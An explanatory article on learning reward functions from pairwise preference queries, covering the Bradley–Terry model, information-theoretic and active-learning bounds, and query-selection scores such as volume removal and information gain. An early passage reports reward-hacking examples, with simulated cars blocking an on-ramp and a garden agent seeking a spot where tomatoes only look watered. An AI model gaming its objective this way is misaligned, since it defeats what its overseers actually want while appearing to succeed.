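# Learning reward functions from few preference queries, and whether the methods scale to complex environments

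## What is a preference query, and why does the number of queries matter?

Preference-based reward learning teaches an AI system what a person wants by asking that person to compare examples of behaviour. In each comparison, called a preference query, the system shows two short examples and the person picks the better one. The person's answer is the query's label. A learning algorithm searches for a scoring rule that would account for the answers, and the system then practises until its behaviour scores well. Developers have used the method to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), language models.

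Each answer to a question with two options gives at most one bit of information and takes a person's time. Researchers therefore try to use few queries, mostly by choosing the questions carefully or by training the system on similar tasks first. They disagree about how much of the reduction in queries found in small navigation tasks carries over to robot control, tasks with camera images, or language models.

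### Agents, rewards and policies

In this example, a robot moves on a grid of 25 cells. Its owner wants it to reach one particular cell and avoid mud on the way, but hasn't told it so. The robot is the agent. Its state is the cell it stands on, its actions are the moves up, down, left and right, and its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to every move. The sum of these numbers over a run is the return, and reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for a policy with a high return. The true reward, which represents the owner's wishes, is −1 for a move onto dry ground, −3 for a move onto mud and +10 for the move onto the goal, where the run ends. The owner may never have put these wishes into numbers, and the robot has no access to the true reward.

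On so small a grid, the owner could write the numbers down, but for most tasks that is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method to deep learning, gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. Plausible formulas also go wrong once an agent optimises them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a traffic simulation that rewards a high average speed. The automated cars learn to block the on-ramp so that no other cars can join the highway. In a toy garden where the agent should water tomatoes, it instead goes to a sprinkler cell from which all the tomatoes look watered, even though they aren't.

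The owner could also demonstrate the task, but few people can demonstrate a gait for a many-jointed machine that isn't shaped like a human. A comparison only requires recognising the better behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In simulated robot control, comparisons made better training data than the exact reward totals, probably because the scale of those totals varied widely. In Atari games, neither was consistently better.

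Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill start with a flawed hand-written reward and learn only a correction to it from preference comparisons. In their four test environments, this method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning the reward from scratch.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The two behaviours in a query are usually segments, short stretches of states and actions. Say that segment A takes the robot over three dry cells, while segment B takes it over a dry cell, a muddy one and another dry one. To learn from the owner's choice, the algorithm needs a link between rewards and answers. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests that is closely related to chess ratings. Write R(A) for the total reward that some candidate reward function gives to segment A. Then

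P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

With the owner's numbers, R(A) = −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and R(B) = −1 − 3 − 1 = −5. The difference is 2, so the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Under the model, an owner with exactly these preferences would still pick the muddy path about 12 times in 100. The probability would be 0.5 if the totals were equal and 0.993 if A's total were higher by 5.

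The learned function, called the reward model, starts with arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them to make the observed answers probable. Let μ be 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and 0.5 for a tie. The cross-entropy loss over all the answers is

loss = −Σ [μ ln P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ) ln P(B preferred to A)].

If the owner picks A in the example, this adds −ln 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss. If the owner picks B, it adds 2.13, and the training step changes the reward model's numbers much more, because the correction grows with the gap between the predicted probability and the label. For the grid, the reward model could be a list of three numbers (dry, mud, goal). Christiano and colleagues used neural networks and assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, to allow for mistakes.

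A label can also reflect the reason for a choice, which Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ask for in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. For example, a label might be 1 when the rejected clip was unsafe and 0.75 when both clips were safe but one was better, so that the loss gives more weight to safety.

Comparing segments only by their total reward can mispredict people's choices. Suppose two segments each contain two dry moves, but one goes towards the goal and the other away from it. Both total −2, so the formula gives each an equal chance of being chosen, though most people would choose the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the total with regret, the amount by which a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones. When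 people compared segments from a delivery task in a grid, regret predicted their choices better than totals did and led to better policies. Regret is also harder to compute, since it depends on the best achievable return from each state under every candidate reward, and most work on few-query learning still uses totals.

### The query loop

Training usually runs in a cycle. The robot first wanders more or less at random while the system records its path. The system cuts pairs of segments from the recording and shows them to the owner. It then fits the reward model to all the answers so far and uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy against that model. The improved robot goes to new places, which provides new segments, and the cycle repeats.

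Repeating the queries during training matters because early segments show only how a barely trained agent behaves. If the robot has never entered the far corner, none of the answers cover what is there. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same volley over and over.

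Continuous questioning is awkward for people, so designers group the queries. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for robot learning, schedules sessions at regular intervals, with a fixed number of queries in each. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) collects queries in batches that several people can answer at once. Kazantzidis and colleagues avoid repeated rounds by taking all the queries from a few minutes of driving in a simulator learned from old recordings, during which a person deliberately visits bad places as well as good ones. Coverage then depends on how well the driver understands the task and on whether the recordings include some failures.

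### Rewards that give the same answers

A reward model can fit every answer and still differ from the true reward. Suppose we add 2 to each number in the robot's grid, so that dry ground earns +1, mud −1 and the goal +12. Every three-move segment gains 6, so the differences between segments and the predicted answers stay the same. But the best policy changes. Runs end at the goal, so a robot that earns +1 for each dry step does best by never reaching it. Knox and colleagues found this failure catastrophic in their own grid experiments. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by giving all runs the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) sets out another solution, which removes the freedom to add a constant by treating a finished run as continuing for ever at zero reward.

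Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalize the problem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by sorting reward functions into equivalence classes, each containing all the functions that would produce the same data. Even unlimited data can only identify the class, not the function within it. This ambiguity is harmless if every function in the class has the same optimal policies.

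Some classes are harmless in this sense. Suppose the owner compares only complete runs from one starting cell. Let Φ be a function that gives each cell any number, with zero at the goal, and add Φ(new cell) − Φ(old cell) to the robot's reward for each move. Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(starting cell), which is the same for all runs, so neither the owner's answers nor the best policy changes.

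A teacher (the person or program that answers the queries) who never errs reveals only the order of the segments. If the teacher instead errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, how often the worse segment wins also reveals the size of the gaps. Knox and colleagues give an example where the size matters. A safe move earns 0, and a gamble earns either +11 or −10 with equal chances. If the +11 becomes +9, the gamble is no longer worth taking, but a teacher who never errs still ranks the three outcomes the same way. Noisy answers could in principle separate the two cases, but the mistakes that do so would be rare. Under the model, the teacher would choose 0 over the win about once in 8,000 comparisons when the win is 9, and once in 60,000 when it is 11. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited answers and noise of exactly the right form, and a learner with a small query budget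 (the number of queries it may ask) has neither.

### What researchers count as cost

Query efficiency is how well a method performs with a given number of queries. That number is a rough measure of how much work people must do. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of clips, each one or two seconds long, and whole experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare complete runs. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work in less than ten times the human time, so ranking the two approaches by number of queries would be misleading. *Beyond Labels* (2026) therefore measures a query by the expected number of seconds a person needs to answer it. In its crowdsourced timings, each extra item added more time when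 people ranked a whole set than when they picked one item from it.

The money saved by using fewer queries depends on who answers them. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing for one Atari agent cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so halving the queries would have saved about $18. The saving would be larger when only an expert can judge, as with the insulin doses and pandemic rules in the reward-repair experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

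For that reason, those experiments used no people. A simulated teacher answered the queries using the true reward, which the experimenter knew but the learner did not. This is standard practice, and such labels cost nothing, but they tend to make a method look better than human labels would. In the simulated robot tasks of 2017, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, although they worked better on one task, where the instructions asked for a robot that stood upright. Simulated answers are also not always possible. Kazantzidis and colleagues needed real users because the true reward of their driving game does not apply inside a learned simulator.

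Environment steps, the moves an agent makes while it trains, are counted separately from queries. Christiano and colleagues asked for preferences on fewer than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), a theoretical study with robot simulations, gives separate bounds for environment samples and preference queries, and *SENIOR* likewise distinguishes efficiency in feedback from efficiency in exploration. A method can use fewer queries by taking more steps or doing more computation. Kazantzidis and colleagues report human burden and computation separately, and the learned simulator for their harder driving task took 42 hours to train on a computing cluster.

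### Measures of success

One way to test a reward model is to check whether it predicts preferences held out of training. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and random guessing would score 0.5. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) applies this test to three reward models for robots. Their agreement with human rankings fell to the low-to-mid 0.6 range for pouring and for reorienting an object, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for tool use.

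The other test is to train a policy on the reward model and measure its return under the true reward. Experimenters often rescale the result so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, count any score above 0.9 as near-optimal. Their grid experiments show that the two tests can give conflicting results. They taught one group to judge segments by total reward. That group's answers fitted the Bradley–Terry formula better than an untaught group's did, but the policies learned from the taught group's answers were comparatively poor.

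The gap also has a theoretical explanation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that training a policy can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model orders behaviours, but training also needs the scores to differ noticeably among the behaviours that the current policy is likely to produce. A reward model for the grid might rank every pair of paths correctly and yet give almost the same score to all the paths an untrained robot takes, so the robot would learn very slowly. The paper's experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. Return is the more informative measure for few-query methods, since the owner wanted a good policy, but it doesn't separate the quality of the answers from the quality of the training.

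### Simple and complex environments

For these methods, an environment is more complex when its state has more dimensions, the agent sees raw images instead of measured positions, tasks last longer, or the reward model has to learn the useful features. The robot's grid is simple in all these respects. Its state is two coordinates, a task takes about a dozen moves, and the reward model is given the features that matter (dry, mud, goal). The tomato garden has 36 state dimensions and runs of 100 steps, the pandemic simulator has 312 dimensions, the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps, and the driving game of Kazantzidis and colleagues provides only colour images.

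## How few queries could suffice in principle?

### Counting bits

If each query has two possible answers, k queries can produce at most 2^k different sequences of answers, so they can distinguish at most 2^k candidate reward functions. A learner therefore needs at least log₂ N answers to identify one of N equally plausible candidates, however well it chooses its queries.

If the robot's grid were enlarged to 32 rows and 32 columns, and the owner's goal could be any of the 1,024 cells, the learner would need at least 10 answers, since 2^10 = 1,024. Ten are enough if the owner always prefers the path that ends fewer moves from the goal. The learner first shows two paths that end side by side in columns 16 and 17, and the answer reveals which half of the grid contains the goal. The next query compares columns 8 and 9 or columns 24 and 25, depending on the answer. Five such answers identify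 the column, and five more identify the row.

Choosing questions of the same kind at random takes many more queries. The grid has 62 boundaries between neighbouring columns or rows, each giving a different question. To locate a goal away from the edges, the system must ask about the four boundaries around its cell. If it draws questions at random without repeats, it needs 53 of the 62 for an even chance of including all four.

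Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whatever the question. If p is the error rate, an answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.2, H(p) is about 0.72, so each answer carries about 0.28 bit and the bound rises from 10 answers to about 36. The formula comes from the theory of communication over noisy lines. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) treats the target's position as a message and each answer as one signal sent over the line. It cites proofs that an average of about log₂ N / (1 − H(p)) answers is necessary and sufficient for the chance of a wrong result to approach zero as N grows.

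With only 1,024 candidates, the extra answers needed to be confident in the result also matter. For search along a line, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound that includes them. For a 5% chance of a wrong result, this bound is about 41 answers, leaving out terms that become negligible for large N.

The obvious remedy for errors is to repeat each question and take a majority vote, but this is wasteful. Asking each of the ten questions 15 times uses 150 answers and finds the goal about 96% of the time. A better method keeps a posterior, the learner's probability distribution over the possible goals given the answers so far, and asks at its median, so that both answers are equally likely. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes this method and reports a proof that the expected distance between the estimate and the target shrinks exponentially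 with the number of queries. A constant error rate therefore makes each bit more expensive, but the number of answers still grows only with log N. (A teacher who makes at most a fixed number of mistakes calls for a different count.)

### Cutting the space of weights

Most learners don't start from a list of candidates, and many instead model the reward as a weighted sum of d features, R(A) = w · φ(A), where φ(A) lists how much of each feature segment A contains and w holds the unknown weights. In the owner's earlier choice between a dry path and a partly muddy one, the dry path's feature counts differ from the muddy path's by +1 for dry ground and −1 for mud. If the owner picks the dry path and doesn't err, w(dry) must be greater than w(mud).

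The query defines a plane through the space of possible weights, and the answer shows which side of it the true weights are on. The weights that agree with every answer so far form a region with flat sides, called the version space. Each useful answer removes part of this region.

Suppose each answer halves the volume of the version space. To know every weight to within a fraction ε of its original range, the learner must shrink that volume to about ε^d of its original size, which takes log₂(1/ε^d) = d log₂(1/ε) answers. With 10 features and ε = 0.01, this is about 66 answers, and making the estimate twice as precise takes only 10 more. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) proves a bound with nearly this form, of order (d − 1) log(√(d − 1)/2ε) accurate answers, for a learner that chooses its queries. For random pairs, the bound is of order d/ε, or about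 1,000 in the same example. It is larger because most random planes miss a small version space, and when a plane misses, the earlier answers already imply the new one.

The halving argument assumes that a suitable plane is always available, but in practice the planes come from pairs of behaviours that the agent can produce. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) studies choosing whichever available query splits the version space most evenly. In its one-dimensional example, at most two queries either cut the version space to less than two-thirds of its length or leave a stretch that no available query can divide. In the second case, the learner has nothing more to learn about the available examples, so uneven splits do little harm.

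In more dimensions, the saving depends on further conditions. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) considers a learner that sorts items into two classes with a linear rule and may ask for either an item's class or a comparison of two items. When every feature is a whole number from 0 to N, about d log N · log(1/ε) queries are enough, compared with about d/ε labelled examples if the learner cannot choose them. The paper also proves that the saving requires some such condition, either limited precision in the features or a minimum distance between the items and the dividing plane. For a similar problem, *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) found that choosing the queries and adding comparisons give a large saving only together, reducing the count to roughly (d + log(1/δ)) log(1/ε), where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

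### Ranking items by comparison

The same geometry limits how few comparisons can identify a ranking. For 100 unrelated items, the lower bound is 525 comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, asked how far this bound falls if each item has a known position in a d-dimensional space and the person ranks items by their distance from an unknown ideal point, a model that includes linear rewards as a special case. The number of possible rankings of n items then grows only like n^(2d), so the lower bound is about 2d log₂ n comparisons. For 100 items in two dimensions, the formula gives about 27. Counting the possible rankings exactly, about 12 million, lowers the bound to 24.

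Their algorithm takes the items in random order and asks about a pair only if the earlier answers leave the result open. If all possible rankings are equally likely and the answers contain no errors, it needs on average no more than a constant times d log₂ n comparisons. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, it never used more than twice the lower bound. Choosing pairs at random is far less efficient. With 100 items in two dimensions, asking about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs gives at most a 50% chance of determining the ranking.

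Some cases need many more comparisons than that average. In two or more dimensions, the items can be arranged so that n − 1 planes border the region for one ranking. To confirm that the ideal point is in that region, the learner has to check every border, so the worst case needs at least n − 1 comparisons, or 99 instead of 24. Jamieson and Nowak considered such arrangements atypical and analysed the average instead, but a designer who needs a guarantee for every possible user cannot rely on that analysis.

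They also tested a version that tolerates errors, using human judgements of the similarity of 100 sounds. The data didn't allow repeated questions, so the algorithm took votes over related pairs. With a two-dimensional model of the sounds, it used 14.5% of the possible comparisons, and its results differed from people's answers on 31% of pairs. A model fitted to all the data differed on 23%, so using only two dimensions caused much of the error, rather than asking too few questions.

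People's answers may also contradict one another, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that no ranking fits them all. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2018) allows for this. An adaptive learner can still find a ranking that disagrees with the answers at most 1 + ε times as often as the best possible ranking does. For n items, the number of comparisons it needs grows only slightly faster than n (as n times a power of log n and log 1/ε), while uniform sampling can need almost every pair.

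Some published lower bounds apply only to random sampling. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) gives a bound of order K² log K comparisons for ranking K attempts at a maths problem. This is more than the K(K − 1)/2 distinct pairs, because random draws repeat some pairs. Ordinary sorting with reliable answers needs about K log K comparisons.

### Near ties

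A constant error rate of 20% simplifies the calculation, but under the Bradley–Terry model errors become more common as the reward gap between the two options shrinks. The table shows the value of an answer when the learner knows the size of the gap but thinks either option is equally likely to be better.

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better side | Bits per answer | Answers per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
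| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.007 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 555 |

When the gap is small, halving it means each answer gives a quarter as much information. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) analyses searches in which every answer is this close to a coin flip, and they again need about log₂ N answers divided by the information in each.

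A query is informative when the remaining candidate reward functions predict different answers to it. If the learner already knows that the owner dislikes mud, another comparison of mud with dry ground adds little, even if the gap between them is wide. As learning goes on, the informative queries are increasingly near ties.

### Why noise weakens the advantage of choosing

When answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the number needed to learn the weights to within ε grows as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). Once the learner knows the weights to within ε, the remaining candidates predict reward gaps that differ by roughly ε. Their predicted probabilities therefore differ by at most about ε/4, and each answer carries information proportional to ε², so halving ε takes a number of answers proportional to 1/ε². Going from ε = 0.01 to 0.005 takes one extra answer per feature if answers are perfect, but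 under Bradley–Terry noise it multiplies the total by about four, whether the learner chooses its queries or draws them at random. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, the guaranteed count also becomes polynomial in 1/ε under the Bradley–Terry model.

Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2015), in *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, made this precise for a broad family of models that includes logistic regression, and so Bradley–Terry with linear rewards. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

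- The true weights belong to the model family, and the answers have exactly the probabilities that the model gives them.
- The learner picks queries from a fixed pool and may repeat one, with a fresh random answer each time.
- The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood, which for Bradley–Terry means minimising the cross-entropy loss.
- The curvature of the loss at any query (its Fisher information) doesn't depend on which answer the person gives.
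- The loss is smooth and bounded, its curvature changes gradually, the true weights lie inside a bounded region, and the pool contains information about every direction in weight space.

The error in the theorem is the expected cross-entropy over the pool, minus what the true weights would achieve. After m answers, with m large, it is approximately

Tr(I_Γ⁻¹ I_U) / m.

Here I_U is the average Fisher information of the whole pool, I_Γ is that of the queries the learner asks, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For random queries the two matrices are equal and the error is d/m. Better queries reduce the numerator but don't change the 1/m factor. Two rounds of queries are enough to get almost all of the benefit. The first is a small random batch that gives a rough estimate, and the second is a batch designed around that estimate.

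The reduction is constant in that it doesn't grow with the accuracy required, but it may still be large. Chaudhuri and colleagues give an example from linear regression with d features, where one feature appears in nearly every item of the pool and each of the others appears in only one item out of d². After m answers, random sampling gives an error of d/m, while asking about the rare features more often gives an error of less than 4/m. With 100 features, the learner therefore needs about 25 times fewer answers.

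Choosing queries can therefore reduce the number needed exponentially or only by a constant factor, depending on where the errors occur. If no question has an error rate above, say, 20%, the number of queries remains logarithmic. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for classification. Earlier guarantees that allowed any kind of error offered at best a constant-factor gain, but the gain can be far larger if the noise satisfies certain conditions. Bradley–Terry teachers satisfy such a condition only if the learner can avoid near ties or doesn't need to resolve them.

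*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) bounds how many queries are needed when some pairs are nearly tied. The learner has a finite pool of pairs, none exactly tied, and must predict the better side of every pair with high probability. Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards. The main term in the upper bound grows with 1/gap², where the gap is the difference in reward between the two sides of a pair, so the closest pairs tend to determine the total. The paper also proves a lower bound. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main term is at most about 1.2 times the lower bound if no gap is above 2, and at most about 19 times if the largest gap is 5.

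One worked example has d pairs, each about a different feature. One pair has a gap of ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that spreads its queries to reduce uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it queries every pair as often as the hardest one requires. A rule that stops querying a pair once its order is clear needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000.

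Training an agent often doesn't require ordering every pair correctly. If two complete behaviours differ by 0.2 in total reward, choosing the worse one loses only 0.2. A learner that accepts such losses can avoid ordering the closest pairs, which takes the most queries.

### Margin and connectivity

In many projects, people collect a dataset first and fit the reward model afterwards, so how much the model can learn depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties that govern how much can be learned from such data. One is the margin, the gap between two items' true scores. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons in the data would reveal a difference between two reward functions.

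Two candidate reward functions, f and g, can disagree about the score gaps in the compared pairs and about the items that will matter at test time. The first disagreement is the mean squared difference between their gaps, and the second is the variance of f − g for a given context. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first to the second over all pairs of candidates. It is zero if two candidates assign the same score gap to every compared pair but disagree on the test items. On the robot's grid, this happens if the queries compare mud with dry ground but never include the goal.

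Their accuracy bound combines the two properties. For any threshold k, the share of test pairs that the learned reward orders correctly is at least

(share of pairs with margin at least k) − D · C / (k² · connectivity),

where D is a constant and C measures the complexity of the reward functions under consideration and shrinks as the data grow. The k² is the same penalty for near ties as in Zhao and Jun's bound.

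In synthetic tests with a two-layer network, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Changing the sampling to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already wide enough. The researchers also trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four language datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, one of the four. The SHP dataset had the highest connectivity to the test set but the smallest margins, and its model was 78% accurate. UltraFeedback's own training data had less connectivity but wider margins, and its model was 82% accurate. Two safety-focused datasets had wide margins but low connectivity, and their models were 74% and 75% accurate.

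A common way to widen margins also reduces connectivity. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with one of the others. A larger N makes the chosen response better and increases the gaps in the learned reward, but it also concentrates the comparisons on top responses, so the middle of the range gets little coverage. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, therefore recommend a larger N when labels are scarce, and a smaller one when labels are easy to get and generating responses is the main constraint. Finding the best of N also takes more effort from the judge than a single comparison, so not all labels require the same effort.

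### Regret bounds for agents that learn as they act

These results concern only the reward model. An agent in an unfamiliar environment must also learn what its actions do. Theorists measure its progress by cumulative regret, the return it loses over all its episodes compared with the best policy. (This differs from regret in the preference model of Knox and colleagues, which was a property of a single segment.) If cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

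Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, prove such a bound for environments where rewards and transitions are smooth functions of the state and action. A kernel, a formula for the similarity of two situations, specifies how smooth they are. In each episode the agent runs two policies from the same starting state, and the teacher gives one answer about which run was better. The answer follows the Bradley–Terry model on total reward. Apart from logarithmic factors and terms for the episode length, cumulative regret is at most of order

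K^(1 − (β − 1)² / (2β(β + 1))), with β = 1 + 2ν/d.

In this formula, ν describes how smooth the functions are, and d is the number of dimensions of the state and action together. For ν = 2.5 and d = 5, β is 2 and the average regret per episode falls like K^(−1/12). Under this guarantee, halving the average regret takes 4,096 times as many answers. With d = 10, it takes about a billion times as many. For extremely smooth functions, the exponent approaches −1/2, and halving the regret takes about four times as many answers.

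These are upper limits on what the algorithm needs, and it may need far less in practice. The paper leaves open whether any method could have a substantially better guarantee. Its bound also contains a factor for the flat ends of the logistic curve, where an answer is almost certain and so reveals little about the size of the gap. If episodes last 10 steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, the factor is about 22,000.

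For linear rewards, the terms for the complexity of the preference model in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) reduce to the number of features, up to logarithmic factors. For non-linear rewards, theorists often use the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of queries in which each answer could still be surprising given the earlier ones. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) notes that this dimension is bounded for linear functions, generalized linear functions such as the logistic model, and polynomials of limited degree.

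### What the bounds leave out for neural networks

Deep neural networks aren't on that list, and using their number of weights as d gives an implausibly high count. For a reward network with 100,000 weights and ε = 0.01, the halving formula gives more than 660,000 perfect answers, yet Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents with a few thousand imperfect ones. The effective dimension must be far lower than the number of weights, because many settings of the weights produce the same reward function and training finds some functions much more readily than others. Its value is unknown and probably depends on the architecture, the earlier training and the task.

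A network's output also isn't linear in its weights, so an answer no longer cuts the weight space with a plane, and the weights consistent with the answers may form many separate regions. If a designer freezes the network and trains only its last layer, the linear theory applies again, with the network's internal features replacing features such as dry ground and mud. The bounds then assume that some weighted sum of those internal features equals the true reward.

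More answers cannot correct a wrong assumption of this kind. Pukdee and colleagues generated synthetic preferences that no Bradley–Terry model could reproduce. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the model was correct.

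## How does an algorithm decide which question to ask next?

To choose its questions, an algorithm needs a way to score a query before anyone answers it. This is easiest when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, because the algorithm can then approximate its posterior over the weights closely. In a driving task with four features, for example, each candidate reward function is a list of four weights, w. After every answer, the algorithm updates the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule:

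new probability of w ∝ P(answer | w) × old probability of w.

P(answer | w) usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting distribution over weights soon has a complicated shape, so the algorithm draws samples from it, using a random walk through the space of weights that spends more time where the probability is higher. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) drew 1,000 samples per round in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. The algorithm uses the samples to predict the answer to each available query, scores each query, and shows the person the one with the best score.

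Finding the best series of queries is computationally intractable in general, so the methods in this section are greedy. They pick the best next query without planning later ones.

### Volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a score called volume removal. It adapts the idea of cutting the space of weights to allow for human error, so an answer makes some weights less likely rather than ruling them out. The method multiplies the probability of each w by P(answer | w), as in Bayes' rule, but doesn't rescale the results to add up to 1. The volume removed is the amount by which the total falls.

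Suppose the algorithm predicts that the person will choose A with probability p. Then answer A removes a volume of 1 − p, and answer B removes p. Since the person could give either answer, the algorithm scores the query by the smaller of the two volumes. The highest possible score is 0.5, which occurs when the algorithm predicts that both answers are equally likely.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in simulated driving, where the algorithm generated each pair of car movements instead of picking it from a ready-made list. It approached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their queries and methods that didn't generate them.

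However, a query can score highly even if its answer is uninformative. An algorithm may be unable to predict an answer because the candidate rewards disagree about it, in which case the answer is informative. But it may also be unable to predict the answer because every candidate implies that the person will be undecided. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query showing the same behaviour twice always gets the maximum score, although its answer reveals nothing. In their view, volume removal had worked in practice because the search for a good query usually got stuck at a local optimum before it reached such a query.

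Nearly identical pairs cause the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the preferred one. Volume removal can lead it to compare 4.9 with 5.1, which splits the range in half but looks the same to a person. If the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the preferred speed, the answer provides about 0.007 bit of information under the Bradley–Terry model. Comparing 2.5 with 7.5 splits the range at the same point and provides about 0.74 bit, a hundred times as much, but volume removal scores both queries 0.5.

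### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed to score queries by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function from one answer. It can be written as

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w),

where H is entropy in bits, as in the earlier formula for noisy answers. H(answer) measures how unsure the algorithm is about what the person will say. The average of H(answer | w) measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the person's reward function, because people don't always answer consistently. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the reward, and only that part can teach the algorithm anything about it.

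Suppose the grid robot has narrowed the owner's goal to four equally likely cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right in the middle row. The owner prefers the path that ends closer to the goal and answers correctly 90% of the time. If both paths end equally far from the goal, the owner picks one at random. The table compares four queries.

| Where the two paths end | Goals that favour each path | Chance of choosing the first path | H(answer) | Average H(answer \| goal) | Information gain | Volume removal score |
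|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 or cell 3 | 2 and 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Cell 1 or cell 2 | 1 and 3 | 30% | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| Cell 2 or two rows below it | 4 and 0 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Just above or just below cell 2 | All tied | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |

For cells 1 and 2, the chance that the owner chooses the path to cell 1 is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. That answer would raise the probability of cell 1 from 25% to 75% and reduce the uncertainty by 0.79 bit. The more likely answer would reduce it by only 0.25 bit, so the average reduction, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.41 bit.

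The paths that end above and below cell 2 look different, but each of the four possible goals is equally far from both. The owner's answer is therefore as unpredictable as it could be, yet the robot would learn nothing about the goal from it. Volume removal would choose this query over the comparison of cells 1 and 2, while information gain would choose the comparison.

With more than a handful of candidates, the algorithm estimates the gain from its posterior samples. For M samples, let pᵢ be the probability that a person with the i-th set of weights would choose A, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. Then

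information gain ≈ H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M.

The calculation takes about as much computation as volume removal. It depends on an assumed model of how people answer. If people are less consistent than the model implies, the algorithm overrates queries they would find hard.

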